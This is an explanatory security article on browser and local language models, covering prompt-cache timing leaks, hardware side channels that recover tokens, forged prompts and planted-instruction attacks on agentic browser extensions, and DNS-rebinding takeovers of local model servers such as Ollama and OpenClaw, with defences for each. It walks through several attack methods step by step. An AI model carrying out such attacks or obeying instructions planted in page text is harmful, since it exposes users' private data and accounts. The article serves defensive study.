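**SafeKV**, which Chu and colleagues built, shares only text that seems harmless. Every new cache entry starts private. Simple rules look for things like email addresses and identity numbers, a small language model checks what the rules miss, and the server's main model decides the doubtful cases, which are fewer than 8% of requests. SafeKV also makes an entry private again if the pattern of requests for it looks like an attack. In over 94% of the test periods, on average, attackers couldn't reliably tell whether a sensitive text was in the cache.

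SafeKV's weakness is its classifier. The small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50% when a text was sensitive only because of what came earlier in a long conversation. SafeKV could also correctly classify a public leaflet on kidney disease as harmless because it contains no personal information, then share it and so reveal that somebody had read it.

**Mirage** (Yan and Zhang, 2026) shares the whole cache and checks for guessing instead. An attacker has to try many continuations of the same opening, which ordinary users rarely do. Mirage answers the first continuation of a sensitive opening at full speed. If the same user soon tries a second, it delays the answers until nearly all uncached ones would have arrived. It also shuffles the order of answers to simultaneous requests, because some servers first process the request whose opening is already cached, and the order alone then reveals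 the right guess.

Yan and Zhang compared the defences by running EarlyBird against three models. The attacker had to find the first token of a secret from a list of 467.

| Defence | Success, 14-billion-weight model | Success, 8 billion | Success, 1.8 billion | Effect on the wait for the first word, ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 33.4% | 6.2% | None |
| Separate caches | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 44–46% longer on the largest model |
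| SafeKV | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% | Almost none, if it classifies the text correctly |
| Mirage | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Within 1.5% |

Chu and colleagues measured larger slowdowns on bigger models. In conversations with several turns, separate caches made the wait for the first word 50% longer on Qwen3-235B and 118% longer on DeepSeek-R1. SafeKV reduced these increases to 12% and 34%. Mirage mainly adds delay for openings under attack, where the wait in one test rose from about 150 to 418 milliseconds.

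Mirage's guarantee depends on the secret being hard to guess. One fast answer barely helps an attacker find a password, but it is enough for the recipe site to check for the leaflet. Yan and Zhang offer a stricter setting that delays even the first request, but it slows every request with a sensitive opening. Mirage also counts guesses separately for each signed-in user, whereas a browser would have to count guesses from all websites together. If it counted them by origin, an attacker with 100 domains would get 100 fast guesses.

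### From cloud servers to one device

All these measurements come from server software. Chu and colleagues used a machine with eight Nvidia H20 processors, which is far more powerful than a laptop. The same leak can occur on a single device if the browser reuses cached prompt openings across sites, but the success rates may differ. Yan and Zhang found that larger models leak more because they take longer to process a prompt, which makes the timing difference easier to measure. A laptop also processes prompts slowly, so even a small model could produce a clear timing difference. Handling one request at a time makes the difference clearer too, and a browser's model may well work that way.

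Separate caches would add less repeated work in a browser than on a server, where many customers send the same text and the model has to process it again for each of them. In one of Chu and colleagues' three datasets, 63% of the cache was reusable between users and none of it within one user's requests. Websites on one laptop would rarely send the same text, except for the instructions that the browser itself adds to every Summarizer request, which aren't secret.

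A browser could therefore compute the cache for its own instructions when it loads the model, let every site use it, and keep everything after that point separate. For Phi-4-mini, which uses 131,072 bytes per token, 200 tokens of instructions would need 26 MB. Chu and colleagues tested the same arrangement on a server, with a shared opening of about 8,192 tokens, and found it slightly faster than SafeKV. This arrangement seems the best choice for a browser because it doesn't depend on recognising private text or suspicious behaviour.

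Separate caches still compete for memory. Suppose the recipe site opens a session with 4,000 tokens, waits an hour and sends a short question. If the answer takes 8 seconds to start instead of starting at once, the browser deleted the site's cache and had to compute it again, so the site can infer that another site may have needed the memory. A fixed allowance for each site would prevent this leak, but reserving space for 4,000 tokens for each of six sites takes 3.1 GB. Deleting every cache after a set idle time would also prevent it and use less memory, as long as the browser never deletes one early to make room for another site.

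### Programs that spy on a local model

Other attacks don't send guesses to the model and look for traces that its work leaves in the hardware.

An early example was LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits published in January 2024. Some graphics processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, so a second program could read what the first had left there. On one AMD card, about 181 MB leaked during one answer from a model with 7 billion weights, enough to reconstruct the answer accurately. The attacker needed a program installed on the device. Web pages couldn't read the leftover data through WebGPU, the browser's interface to the graphics processor, because browsers add memory checks to the graphics programs that pages run.

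Clearing the memory fixes that flaw. The later attacks are harder to prevent, because they use caches and drivers that are working as designed.

#### Reading tokens from the processor's cache

To process a token, a model first looks up the token's row of numbers in a large table. Most software for local models does this lookup on the main processor, even if a graphics processor does the rest, and the row then stays briefly in the main processor's cache. In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a spy program that opens the same model file. To save memory, the operating system gives the spy program and the model's software the same physical copy of the file. The spy program repeatedly removes rows from the cache and times how long they take to load again. If a row loads quickly, the model has just used it, which reveals the token.

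The model generates its output one token at a time, so the spy also learns the order. The spy gets the prompt's tokens almost all at once and out of order, and uses a specially trained language model to rearrange them. In tests on five models, the reconstructed answers differed from the originals by 5.2% of their characters on average, and the prompts by 17.3%. Long prompts were reconstructed much less accurately, with only about a third of the text matching character by character at around 200 tokens, although the meaning was usually still recognisable.

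Gao and colleagues ran their main tests on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i9-13900K, and two other Intel desktop processors gave similar results. The attack worked on all ten programs they tried for running local models, including Ollama and LM Studio. When the programs used a graphics processor, it worked on only nine, because the tenth did the lookup on the graphics processor.

The attacker was an installed program without special privileges. A web page can't carry out this attack as described, because it can't open the model's file or use the processor instruction that removes data from the cache. But if the browser's model uses the same kind of lookup, an ordinary program on the patient's laptop might be able to read the clinic's letter. Gao and colleagues suggest controlling which programs can share the model file's memory. Not sharing it made loading 17% slower, and used 32%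 more memory when two or more copies of the software were running.

#### Reading answers as the software turns them into text

Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, attack the last step instead. A model produces token numbers, and software on the main processor looks up the text for each one. The spy doesn't need access to the model's file:

1. It sends its own prompts to the same running model and records the cache activity for each known token in the answers. This takes as few as 250 requests, or about six minutes.
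2. When somebody else uses the model, the spy watches a piece of program code that it shares with the model's software. Activity there tells it that a lookup is about to start.
3. It has already filled the smallest cache on the processor core with its own data, and now checks which of the cache's 64 sections the lookup disturbed.
4. Thousands of tokens share those 64 sections, so one measurement identifies the right token less than 1% of the time. A language model trained on the recorded examples works out which sequence of words would fit the whole series.

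The first tests used a laptop with an Intel Core i7-8650U and a desktop with a Core i7-11700K. Depending on the model, software and computer, the spy recovered the meaning of 57 to 87% of full answers in general conversations and 60 to 93% in medical ones, as judged by another language model.

That judge was lenient, accepting a reconstruction about "cyanobacteria and fungi" as equivalent to a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. Most of the tests also combined recorded cache measurements with existing texts. In a live test on OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on the user's own machine, the spy recovered the meaning of 30% of answer openings, compared with 62% in the matching controlled test. On a newer Intel processor, a Core i9-13950HX, the rates for openings were 38% for one model and 32% for another.

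The attacker was again an installed program, which had to run on the same processor core as the model's software and measure differences of a few processor cycles. It used the same cache-clearing instruction as Gao and colleagues. Web pages can't choose their core, and their clocks are too coarse to measure such small differences. But a page could perform the first step through the Prompt API. Scripts can also measure a processor's cache indirectly, as Spectre showed, so a version for web pages is conceivable, but neither study demonstrated one.

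The recorded examples work only until the model's software restarts, because the restart moves the lookup table to a different place in memory. Running a separate model process for each site would help, even if all the processes shared the same weights, because examples recorded from the recipe site's process wouldn't work on the clinic's. An installed spy program would need a way to send prompts through the clinic's process, and the browser shouldn't provide one.

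#### Spying through automatic memory transfers

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied Nvidia's GH200, a data-centre chip that combines a main processor and a graphics processor. When the graphics processor often uses data from the main processor's memory, the system moves that data closer to the graphics processor. Customers can rent separate sections of the graphics processor, but the sections share the counters and the driver that manage these moves. A spy program in one section repeatedly triggers moves of its own data and times them. These moves take longer when another customer's work keeps the driver busy.

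The spy could tell from these delays which of 20 language models another customer was running, with about 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained the spy on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's. The spy didn't recover any text, but in a small test with 20 prompts to Gemma 3 1B, its estimates of the total number of tokens in a prompt and answer were off by an average of 4.6.

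Two cooperating programs could also use the shared counters to exchange about 8,500 bits per second, with a 1.5% error rate. At that speed, the 25 bits for "heron" would take about 3 milliseconds to send, compared with over four minutes through the model's response times. Nvidia didn't consider any of this a security issue. It said that the information is coarse and that customers who don't trust each other don't share the chip's internal connection. Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that their attack doesn't require customers to share it.

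The attacker was another customer's program, and neither a web page nor a personal computer was involved. Even if the results carried over to websites on one device, they would matter little, because a page usually knows which model its browser has and can already estimate the length of another site's request from how long its own request waits.

### How requests in the same batch affect each other

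Servers often run several prompts through a model as a batch because this uses the processor more efficiently. The prompts keep separate contexts, but one prompt can still slightly change the numbers the model computes for another.

The reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of every result and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and so does the next sum. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Software for language models often changes the order of its sums depending on how many prompts it is processing. The differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks next when two are almost tied, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

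The AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Its researchers sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large Qwen model with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. When they made the order of the sums independent of the batch, a property called batch invariance, all 1,000 answers were identical.

This breaks the proof's assumption that the procedure f doesn't vary with the load. A website could exploit this by finding a prompt that leaves two words nearly tied and checking which one comes back. It would learn that someone else was using the model at that moment, but response times reveal that more easily. When random word choice is switched on, the signal nearly disappears. If another site's request changed the chance of a word from 50% to 50.01%, the recipe site would need tens of millions of answers to notice.

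The effect can be much stronger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many specialised parts, called experts. Some of these models limit how many tokens from a batch each expert accepts. If one customer's tokens fill an expert, the model has to drop another customer's tokens or send them elsewhere. In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024), Hayes, Shumailov and Yona used this in a small experiment to change the answers to other people's prompts. Later that year, in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues recovered another user's prompt from a two-layer version of the model Mixtral.

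Processing each prompt separately prevents both kinds of interference. This adds little delay on a personal device because several sites rarely need the model at the same moment. Phi-4-mini has no experts, so it already avoids the kind of interference that depends on them. If a browser did batch prompts from different sites, it would need batch-invariant calculations, and sites using a mixture-of-experts model must not share a limit on the number of tokens each expert can process. The browser should also split long prompts into pieces of the same size whether or not the model is busy, since the size of the pieces can also change the rounding.

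Hardware can also leak which experts a model is using. Weiss and colleagues describe an earlier attack called MoEcho, in which a program identifies those experts and infers text from the pattern of use. The attack requires access to performance counters on the graphics processor or to memory that holds the experts, so it isn't evidence that a web page could do the same.

### One site slowing or blocking another

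The Web Machine Learning Community Group says in section 7.2 of its specification for the Summarizer, Writer and Rewriter APIs that browsers should keep one page's use of the model from interfering too much with another page, including that page's own use of the model. For example, a background tab that calls the model repeatedly shouldn't be able to keep the foreground tab from using it, and no page should be able to tie up the graphics processor indefinitely with long texts.

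The group suggests queues, rate limits, abuse detection, and different treatment for pages the user is actively using. It doesn't require any of these, and each leaves some decisions to the browser.

A queue alone doesn't stop one site from delaying others by filling it. Suppose the recipe site submits 20 prompts of 4,000 tokens each. At 500 tokens a second, each prompt takes 8 seconds to process, so the clinic's request waits behind them for at least 160 seconds. If the browser allows each site only one request in the queue, the clinic waits for one prompt and its answer. The browser can shorten the wait further by processing prompts in pieces of 250 tokens and alternating between sites. The clinic's turn then comes within half a second, although its own prompt takes up to twice as long while both sites are active.

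**Rate limits** stop a site from taking a large share of the computer's processing power over an hour or a day. If the browser counts requests by origin, a site can get around the limit by embedding frames from many origins it controls. It makes more sense to count all requests under the top-level site together, but then an advertiser's frame on a clinic's site could use up the clinic's allowance unless the browser also limits each frame.

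**Priority for the active tab** reduces delays for the page the user is waiting for. If a clinic's site is in the active tab and a recipe site is in the background, the clinic's request goes first. But the recipe site can still infer from delays in its own requests when the user is working with the model in another tab. It also gets priority whenever its own tab is active.

The specification lets a browser reject a request with an `UnknownError` if it can't otherwise prevent these problems. This keeps the computer usable, but if the browser rejects requests only when other sites are using the model, a site can also learn of that use from the error. Sites may be able to detect that the model is busy without calling it. The model often runs on the same graphics processor that draws web pages, so a page could watch for stutters in its own animations.

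To stop sites from learning about each other through delays, the browser would have to give each one a fixed share of the model's time, even when the others aren't using theirs. With two sites, the clinic's 2-second prompt would always take 4 seconds, and with six it would take 12. The number of shares would also have to stay the same when the user opened or closed a tab, since a change in speed would reveal that too. Few users would accept such a slow model just to hide when another site is using it.

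## The path from a web page to the model

A website can time the model or slow it down only after the browser has accepted the site's calls. When the patient clicks "Summarise" on the clinic's page, a script opens a session and submits the letter. In Chrome, the call goes from the page's renderer process to the browser process, then to a separate process that runs the model. The answer then returns to the page.

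| Step | What the browser checks | What has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Secure connection | Whether the page came over HTTPS | The browser |
| Permissions policy | Whether this page or frame may use the model | The browser, and the outer page's choice of frames |
| User activation | Whether the user has clicked or typed, if the model isn't downloaded yet | Partly the renderer process, which could fake a click |
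| Message to the browser process | Which origin the renderer may act for, and whether the message is well formed | The browser process |
| Model process | The type and size of the input | The model software, for keeping sessions apart |
| Returned text | Possibly whether the text is harmful | Nothing: the page should treat the text as untrusted |

### Secure connections and open pages

The Prompt API works only on pages loaded over HTTPS, according to MDN. On an unencrypted connection, whoever runs a café's wifi could add a script to the clinic's page, and the script would run with the clinic's origin. HTTPS prevents this, but it doesn't make a site honest, and the recipe site can use it too.

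The Web Machine Learning Community Group also requires the page to be open. If the user has left a page and the browser is keeping it in memory for the back button, its calls fail. A background tab still counts as open.

Chromium requires powerful new features to work only over a secure connection. Ideally, they should also work only in the outermost page and only after a user gesture. The Prompt API meets the first condition and relaxes the other two.

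### Why embedded frames need permission

W3C's *Permissions Policy* lets a page switch browser features on or off for itself and the frames it embeds. By default, the page in the address bar and frames from the same origin can use the model, and frames from other origins can't. The clinic can give a map company's frame access with the `allow` attribute. It can also send a header with the page, such as `Permissions-Policy: language-model=(self "https://maps.example")`. MDN's *Permissions-Policy* explains that a frame from another origin then needs both the attribute and its origin on the header's list. If a developer mistakenly adds the attribute to a frame from an unlisted origin, the header still blocks that frame from using the model. An empty list, `language-model=()`, switches the model off for the page and all its frames.

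The patient chose to visit the clinic's site, and the address bar shows only the clinic's address. The clinic put the advertiser's frame on the page. Without the rule, an advertiser with frames on thousands of sites could run prompts on the computers of everyone who visited those sites. Only the clinic knows why each frame is on its page, so it makes sense for the clinic to decide which frames can use the model.

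The rule doesn't protect against several other ways of reaching the model:

- If the clinic loads the advertiser's code as a script instead of a frame, the code runs with the clinic's origin and can use the model without further permission. It can also read the letter directly.
- A hostile outer page can give permission to any frame it likes.
- A frame without permission can send its prompt to the outer page, which can run it and return the answer if it wants to cooperate.
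- The company behind a blocked frame can still use the model on its own website.

The policy therefore helps a site control the frames it embeds, but it doesn't protect the user from the site itself.

### What a click authorises

Published descriptions differ on whether a page still needs a click once the model is on the device. Mozilla says it does, to stop apps from using the model's resources without user interaction. Chrome for Developers (2024) says an interaction is required only until the download is complete.

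The browser makers' shared test for the Prompt API, WPT's *Language Model Create User Activation*, requires browsers to let a page open a session without a recent click once the model is present.

The check protects the user from an unwanted download but does little to limit use of the model afterwards. On a laptop that already has the model, the recipe site could run prompts from a background tab that the user has never clicked in. Only rate limits or a permission prompt would prevent that.

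A hijacked renderer may not need a real click to start the download. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* lists forged user gestures among the things Chrome doesn't yet protect against. The download would use several gigabytes of the user's data and disk space, which is minor compared with what else an attacker could attempt from a hijacked renderer.

### The message to the browser process

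Chromium compares the browser process to the core of an operating system. It has to handle requests from renderers that an attacker may control.

A check inside the renderer is useful only while the renderer works properly. In Chromium, the process with the power to carry out a request must also check whether the feature is available, because a hijacked renderer could otherwise switch the feature on for itself. For the same reason, the browser process needs to check the permissions policy even if the renderer has already done so.

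The browser process must also identify the origin that is calling. According to Chromium's guidance for developers, the browser process should already have this information from loading the page, and a message in which the renderer supplies its own origin is "a conceptual error, and quite possibly, a vulnerability". When the clinic's page calls the model, the browser process should look up the origin in its own records and attach the session to it.

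*SoK* (2026), a survey of how attackers break into browsers, describes the code that receives these messages as a recurring source of memory errors. An attacker who exploits such an error in the browser process gains far more power than the renderer had. That process contains roughly 12 million lines of code, counting modules such as the password manager.

### The model process and its reply

Chrome's model software runs in its own process, which enters a sandbox when it starts. The Chromium project describes it as a service for loading trusted models that may process untrustworthy data. Google supplies the model, and the prompt can come from any website.

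The same code passes most of the model's files to the process as read-only, but a developer noted that the weights file should be read-only too. An attacker who took over the process and could write to that file could change the model's answers to every website. The note appears to be old, so Chrome may have fixed this since.

Chromium (2023) defines the reply as a series of messages, each containing a piece of text and, optionally, some scores between 0 and 1. The scores probably come from a safety filter. If the browser filters out an answer, the page gets a `NotReadableError` instead. Otherwise the browser passes the text to the page that made the request, and discards any remaining text if the page has cancelled the request.

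### Chrome's security guidelines for large models

The main goals of Chromium's guidelines for large models are to stop attackers from running their own code and to stop user information from leaking between origins. Keeping the model's weights secret isn't a goal, because people can inspect any file on their own computers.

**The rule of two** covers the first goal by allowing code at most two of three risky properties: handling untrustworthy data, using a programming language that doesn't prevent memory errors, and running with high privileges. Chromium's *Security rules* shortens this to a ban on using an unsafe language to handle untrustworthy data in the browser process. Model software usually has the first two properties, so it can't run with high privileges and must run outside the browser process.

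Complex inputs such as images, audio and video need to be decoded in a sandboxed process that handles only one site. A model process that serves every site isn't isolated in this way. If it decoded pictures itself, a malicious picture from a recipe site could attack the same process that holds a letter from a clinic's site. The browser can avoid this by decoding the picture in the recipe site's renderer and sending the model plain pixels.

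**Typed messages** restrict the form of the data that arrives. If a message contained a picture as three separate lists of red, green and blue values, the receiver would have to check that the lists were equally long. A single list of pixels, each with three values, makes that check unnecessary.

Types don't catch every error, so the receiver also has to check sizes. Suppose a message describes a picture 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high. Multiplying the two gives

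65,536 × 65,537 = 4,295,032,832 pixels,

but an unsigned 32-bit number can't exceed 4,294,967,295, so the result wraps round to 65,536. Software that reserved memory for 65,536 pixels and then wrote the whole picture would overwrite whatever came next in memory. Chromium's developers are expected to use arithmetic that detects this and to reject the message. The browser process can also shut down the renderer that sent it.

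Under the **tokenization exception**, Chromium doesn't count processing as complex if the model software only splits text into tokens and then computes an answer. A text prompt can therefore go to the model process without a separate decoding step. The exception concerns only memory errors, so text that qualifies can still mislead the model.

**Separate sessions** serve the second goal, since Chrome uses the same model for several purposes.

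### Why a model cannot clean untrusted text

Chromium's developers must also assume that anyone who controls any input to a model controls all of its output. They may not use a model to sanitise untrusted data, that is, to make it safe for other software.

Suppose the recipe site wants to remove hidden instructions from readers' comments before summarising them. It asks the model to copy each comment and leave out anything addressed to an AI. An attacker writes a comment that persuades the model to output a sentence of the attacker's choice, and the site treats that sentence as clean. A second model checking the output may catch more attacks, but it also has to read text that the attacker influenced.

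The encoding that stops browsers from running comments as code is more reliable than the protections available for a model. A programmer can prove that the encoded text never contains `<`, the character that opens an HTML tag, whatever the comment says. For a model's protections, the best available evidence is usually a success rate in tests.

Even a high rate may not help much against someone who keeps trying. Suppose the model catches 99% of malicious comments, and an attacker tries 300 wordings that each have an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one works is

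1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The recipe site might notice 300 strange comments, so the attacker can test them on their own copy of the same model and post only one that works.

The Web Machine Learning Community Group asks browser makers to do their utmost to ensure that the Rewriter rewrites its input instead of producing arbitrary text prompted by that input. This will make ordinary mistakes rarer, but a website still shouldn't insert the Rewriter's output into a page as HTML, because a comment given to the Rewriter could cause the model to write a script.

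Limiting the form of the output is safer. Chromium allows either parsing the output in a sandboxed process or restricting it to simple types, such as a list of numbers. With the Prompt API, a site can require answers to match a format. If the recipe site allows only "positive" or "negative" as the label for a comment, a hostile comment can get the wrong label but can't make the model produce anything else. A free-text field in the format doesn't have this protection.

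### How attackers could forge the user's prompts

Users can also reach an assistant's model by typing tasks into a panel in the browser. Lee and colleagues studied this path in two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions: Nanobrowser, Sider, Eko, Magical, WebPilot, HARPA AI and Bardeen. They found most of the extensions among the first 40 results for "AI agent" in Chrome's extension store in October 2025. Sider had 6 million users.

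The systems had broadly the same design:

- **The task panel** is where the user types.
- **The background process** sends the user's tasks to a language model and carries out the resulting actions. It doesn't display web pages, so the designers trust it.
- **Content scripts** are pieces of the assistant's code that run inside web pages, where they read text and operate buttons.
- **Storage** holds settings, past conversations and keys for AI services.

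Messages between these parts go through the browser process. Vibe divides the work among its processes slightly differently but also keeps the assistant's main work away from web pages.

The content script is the weak point because it shares a renderer process with the page. The script engine normally keeps the script and the page apart, so the page can't use the content script's privileges. An attacker who hijacks the renderer can bypass the script engine and send any message the content script could send.

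Lee and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already hijacked the renderer showing the attacker's page. This is a demanding assumption, but browsers with site isolation are supposed to withstand a hijacked renderer. Between January 2023 and December 2025, researchers disclosed about six memory errors in Chrome a month, and an average of at least one bug every two months let attackers run their own code in a renderer. Lee and colleagues carried out the attacks on an older version of Chromium, using two known bugs.

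**Forged user prompts** worked against eight of the nine systems. The background process accepted any message that looked like a user's task, without checking where it came from. The attacker could then request anything the user could. In all eight systems this included reading pages from other websites, and in Nanobrowser, Eko and BrowserOS it also included clicking and typing.

In one demonstration, Lee and colleagues made BrowserOS open a paper on a test copy of a conference's submission site, summarise the abstract and send the summary to the attacker's server. In another, Nanobrowser wrote a phishing email based on the user's past conversations and sent it from the user's Gmail account. An attacker targeting an ordinary browser would have needed another bug to escape the renderer's sandbox. WebPilot resisted forged prompts because it only reads and summarises pages.

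**Reading stored data** worked against all nine systems. Seven exposed the key to an AI service, which an attacker could use at the user's expense. Five exposed past conversations. Magical and Bardeen exposed neither, but they did reveal the user's email address.

The browser process did check these requests for stored data, by confirming that the assistant's content script was running in the renderer that sent them. But the assistant was working on the attacker's page at the time, so its content script was running in that renderer and the request passed. HARPA AI had put its data in a store that content scripts couldn't open, but it defeated this protection by letting them request the data by message.

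### Who really sent the message?

A hijacked renderer can put anything in a message, including a false origin or a false claim that the user typed the text. A password wouldn't help if the renderer had a copy, because the attacker could read it. But the renderer can't change which process it is, so the browser process can look up the origin in its own records.

The trusted process must therefore determine a message's origin itself and never rely on the origin the sender claims. The browser process already does this when a renderer requests cookies.

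Chrome already supplied the information the assistants needed to detect a forged task. When an extension receives a message, the browser process attaches the sender's origin and address, and Chromium treats any way for a hijacked renderer to fake them as a security bug. A forged task would have carried the origin of the attacker's page instead of the task panel's, but the extensions' background processes didn't check the origin or address before accepting a task.

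A message can contain text that its sender didn't write, so knowing the sender doesn't establish who wrote the text. If the user copies a paragraph from the recipe site into the task panel, the message comes from the panel, but the recipe site wrote part of it. The browser can verify that a prompt came from the clinic's page, but not that every sentence in the letter is harmless.

### Four guidelines for assistants

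Lee and colleagues recommend four defences, on the assumption that renderers are untrusted and that the task panel and background process are sound:

1. **Verify where user prompts come from.** The background process should accept tasks only from the assistant's own task panel.
2. **Control access to stored data.** Renderers should have no direct access. A content script can ask the background process, which returns only items on an approved list, such as the user's colour theme.
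3. **Expose as little information as possible.** The approved list should be short, and the background process should do the sensitive work. Sider let content scripts read the key to an AI service just to test whether the service was available, which the background process could have done itself.
4. **Preserve the integrity of the user's prompt.** Text on web pages shouldn't be able to change the task that the user set.

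The first three are ordinary access controls, and developers can add them without redesigning the assistant. The fourth is harder because it has to work against attacks that use only a page's text and don't exploit a bug. Lee and colleagues tried keeping page text away from the assistant's planner, along with having another language model compare each proposed action with the plan and the user's request.

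In a test on 100 tasks with planted instructions, this reduced the attacks' success rate from 89% to zero in BrowserOS and from 52% to zero in Nanobrowser. BrowserOS's completion rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 20% to 14%, while Nanobrowser's stayed about the same.

None of the 100 attacks succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. The planted instructions also weren't designed to fool the checking model. A hostile page may have influenced both the proposed action and the reasons given to that model, so Chromium's warning about using models to clean data applies here too. Keeping page text out of the plan is probably the more reliable defense. In BrowserOS, it stopped 85 of the 100 attacks without the checking model.

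Lee and colleagues didn't test closed-source browsers, because they needed the source code to analyse the designs precisely. Their results therefore don't show whether Google's assistant in Chrome or OpenAI's Atlas browser has the same flaws. By the time they published, BrowserOS had fixed the problems they reported, and they were waiting for the other developers to reply.

BrowserOS then redesigned its task panel to send prompts as web requests to a small server on the user's computer. Lee and colleagues found that an attacker's page could forge these requests too, this time without hijacking the renderer.

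## Model servers that websites can reach on the user's own machine

Like BrowserOS, programs such as Ollama, Jan and llama.cpp can run a small server on the user's computer. People use them to run models while keeping their conversations off the internet. Many of these programs copy the format of OpenAI's cloud service, so an application written for that service can use a local model instead. OpenAI's service rejects requests without a secret key, but Ollama doesn't require one by default.

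The programs usually listen at 127.0.0.1, also called `localhost`, a loopback address that always refers to the computer using it. Other computers can't connect to a server there, but the user's browser can, because it runs on the same machine. If the patient with the two tabs also runs Ollama, the recipe site's script can try to contact it directly, bypassing the browser's separate sessions and its permissions for frames. The user also talks to this model, so those conversations may be at risk.

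Duma (2025), in *Private by Design or Exposed by Default?*, tested 14 programs for running local models and found that a hostile website could exploit eight of them. In several cases the site could read private conversations, list the installed models or run prompts. Duma did the tests before browsers began asking users whether to allow websites to connect to local programs, so the same attacks may now trigger a permission request or fail. The results still show that many developers had relied on the loopback address to prevent unauthorized access.

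### Why the same-origin policy leaves this route open

The same-origin policy mainly restricts reading. The browser sends a simple request straight away, then checks the `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` header in the reply to decide whether the script may read the reply. By then the server has already acted on the request, so a site could keep the model busy for hours even if it can't read the answers.

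The browser checks with the server before sending some requests, such as those with a custom header or a body labelled as JSON, the data format that most model servers use. This check is called a "preflight" request. It protects a server that accepts only correctly labelled JSON, but not one that processes any text it receives or one that approves every preflight. A server that answers with the wildcard `*` lets every website read its replies.

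**WebSockets** are connections that stay open so that both sides can send messages at any time, which suits an assistant that reports its progress. The same-origin policy doesn't stop a page from opening a WebSocket to another origin and reading what comes back. The browser attaches an `Origin` header with the page's origin, which the page's script can't change. The server has to check this header and refuse connections from unrecognized origins.

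**DNS rebinding** makes the local server look like part of the attacker's own website. DNS is the system that translates host names into network addresses, and the owner of a domain controls the translation. van Ieperen (2026), in *Local Network Access Standard*, describes how the attack works. If the recipe site used it:

1. The browser would look up the site's name, get the address of the site's real server and load the page.
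2. The site's owner would change the translation, so that the same name led to 127.0.0.1.
3. The page's script would send a request to its own site. The browser would look up the name again and deliver the request to the model server.
4. The scheme, host name and port would be the same as before, so the browser would let the script read the reply.

This works even if the server hasn't approved any other origin. But the request still contains the recipe site's name, because the browser copies the host name from the URL into the `Host` header. The server can recognise the attack by checking whether the host name there is `localhost`. Checking only the `Origin` header may not be enough, since browsers leave it out of some requests to a page's own origin.

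### Flaws in Ollama, OpenClaw and Jan

**Ollama** was vulnerable to DNS rebinding until version 0.1.29, released in March 2024. *Technical Advisory* (Doussot, 2024), published by the security company NCC Group, reported that a website could use all the server's functions, sometimes within three seconds of the page loading. The site could chat with the models, delete them or overload the computer.

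A website could also steal files through Ollama. Ollama had functions for building a model from files on the disk and for uploading a model to another server, and Doussot combined them to copy out a text file unrelated to AI. If the patient had saved the clinic's letter somewhere Ollama could read, the recipe site could have obtained it without access to the clinic's tab. Ollama's developers fixed the code on the day they received the report and released the new version six days later.

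The assistant **OpenClaw** can run commands, send messages and read files on the user's devices. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a website could take it over. OpenClaw is controlled through a local server, its gateway, which accepted WebSocket connections and authenticated them with a password or token. The developers had assumed that connections from the same computer were trustworthy, but these include connections opened by web pages in the user's browser.

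The gateway therefore didn't limit wrong password guesses from local connections, so a page could try hundreds a second. After a correct guess, the gateway registered the page as a trusted device without asking the user. The page could then tell the assistant to search private messages or run commands, for example. Oasis Security carried out the takeover from an unrelated website, and the user would have seen no sign of it.

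OpenClaw's maintainers called the flaw serious but conditional, in an advisory that the vulnerability database OSV published as *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026). The attack worked only if the user had chosen a password instead of a token, and only if the password was guessable. This condition makes a big difference. At 500 guesses a second, a dictionary of 200,000 words takes less than seven minutes. Trying every combination of 12 lower-case letters takes

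26¹² / 500 ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds,

or about six million years. Oasis Security's statement that any website could take control is therefore too broad, though many people do choose passwords that are in a dictionary.

The maintainers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours. According to OSV, the gateway now checks the origin of more kinds of browser connection, limits wrong guesses from browsers even on the same computer, and no longer pairs silently with unfamiliar browser clients. The origin check alone would have stopped the recipe site at its first step. The other two changes still help if an attacker runs a script on a page the gateway trusts.

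**Jan** has had this kind of problem more than once. *In Localhost We Trust*, by the security company Snyk, reports that other origins could reach the engine Jan used. Duma's reports led to fixes in both Jan and another program, Text Generation WebUI. Yet *CVE-2026-66005 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, describes another flaw in Jan versions up to 0.8.4. The server replaced the user's list of trusted hosts with a wildcard that accepted any origin.

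Attackers on the local network, or websites using DNS rebinding, could run the model and read its replies. They could also use tools connected to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of linking models to other software. Until Jan's developers corrected the code, users who had carefully filled in the list had good reason to believe it was keeping other websites out.

### The browser's permission for local network access

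Browser makers have tried to protect local servers whose developers don't add these checks. Under an earlier proposal, Private Network Access, the browser would have asked the local server to approve requests from public websites. The proposal caused compatibility problems, and Google put it on hold. Under its successor, Local Network Access, the browser asks the user to approve these requests instead.

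Chrome for Developers (2025) announced a first version of the local network access prompt for testing in Chrome 138. The prompt reached ordinary users in Chrome 142, according to the University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission*. Its adoption seems to have sped up because researchers revealed in June 2025 that tracking scripts from Meta and Yandex had been passing identifiers from websites to the companies' own Android apps through the loopback address.

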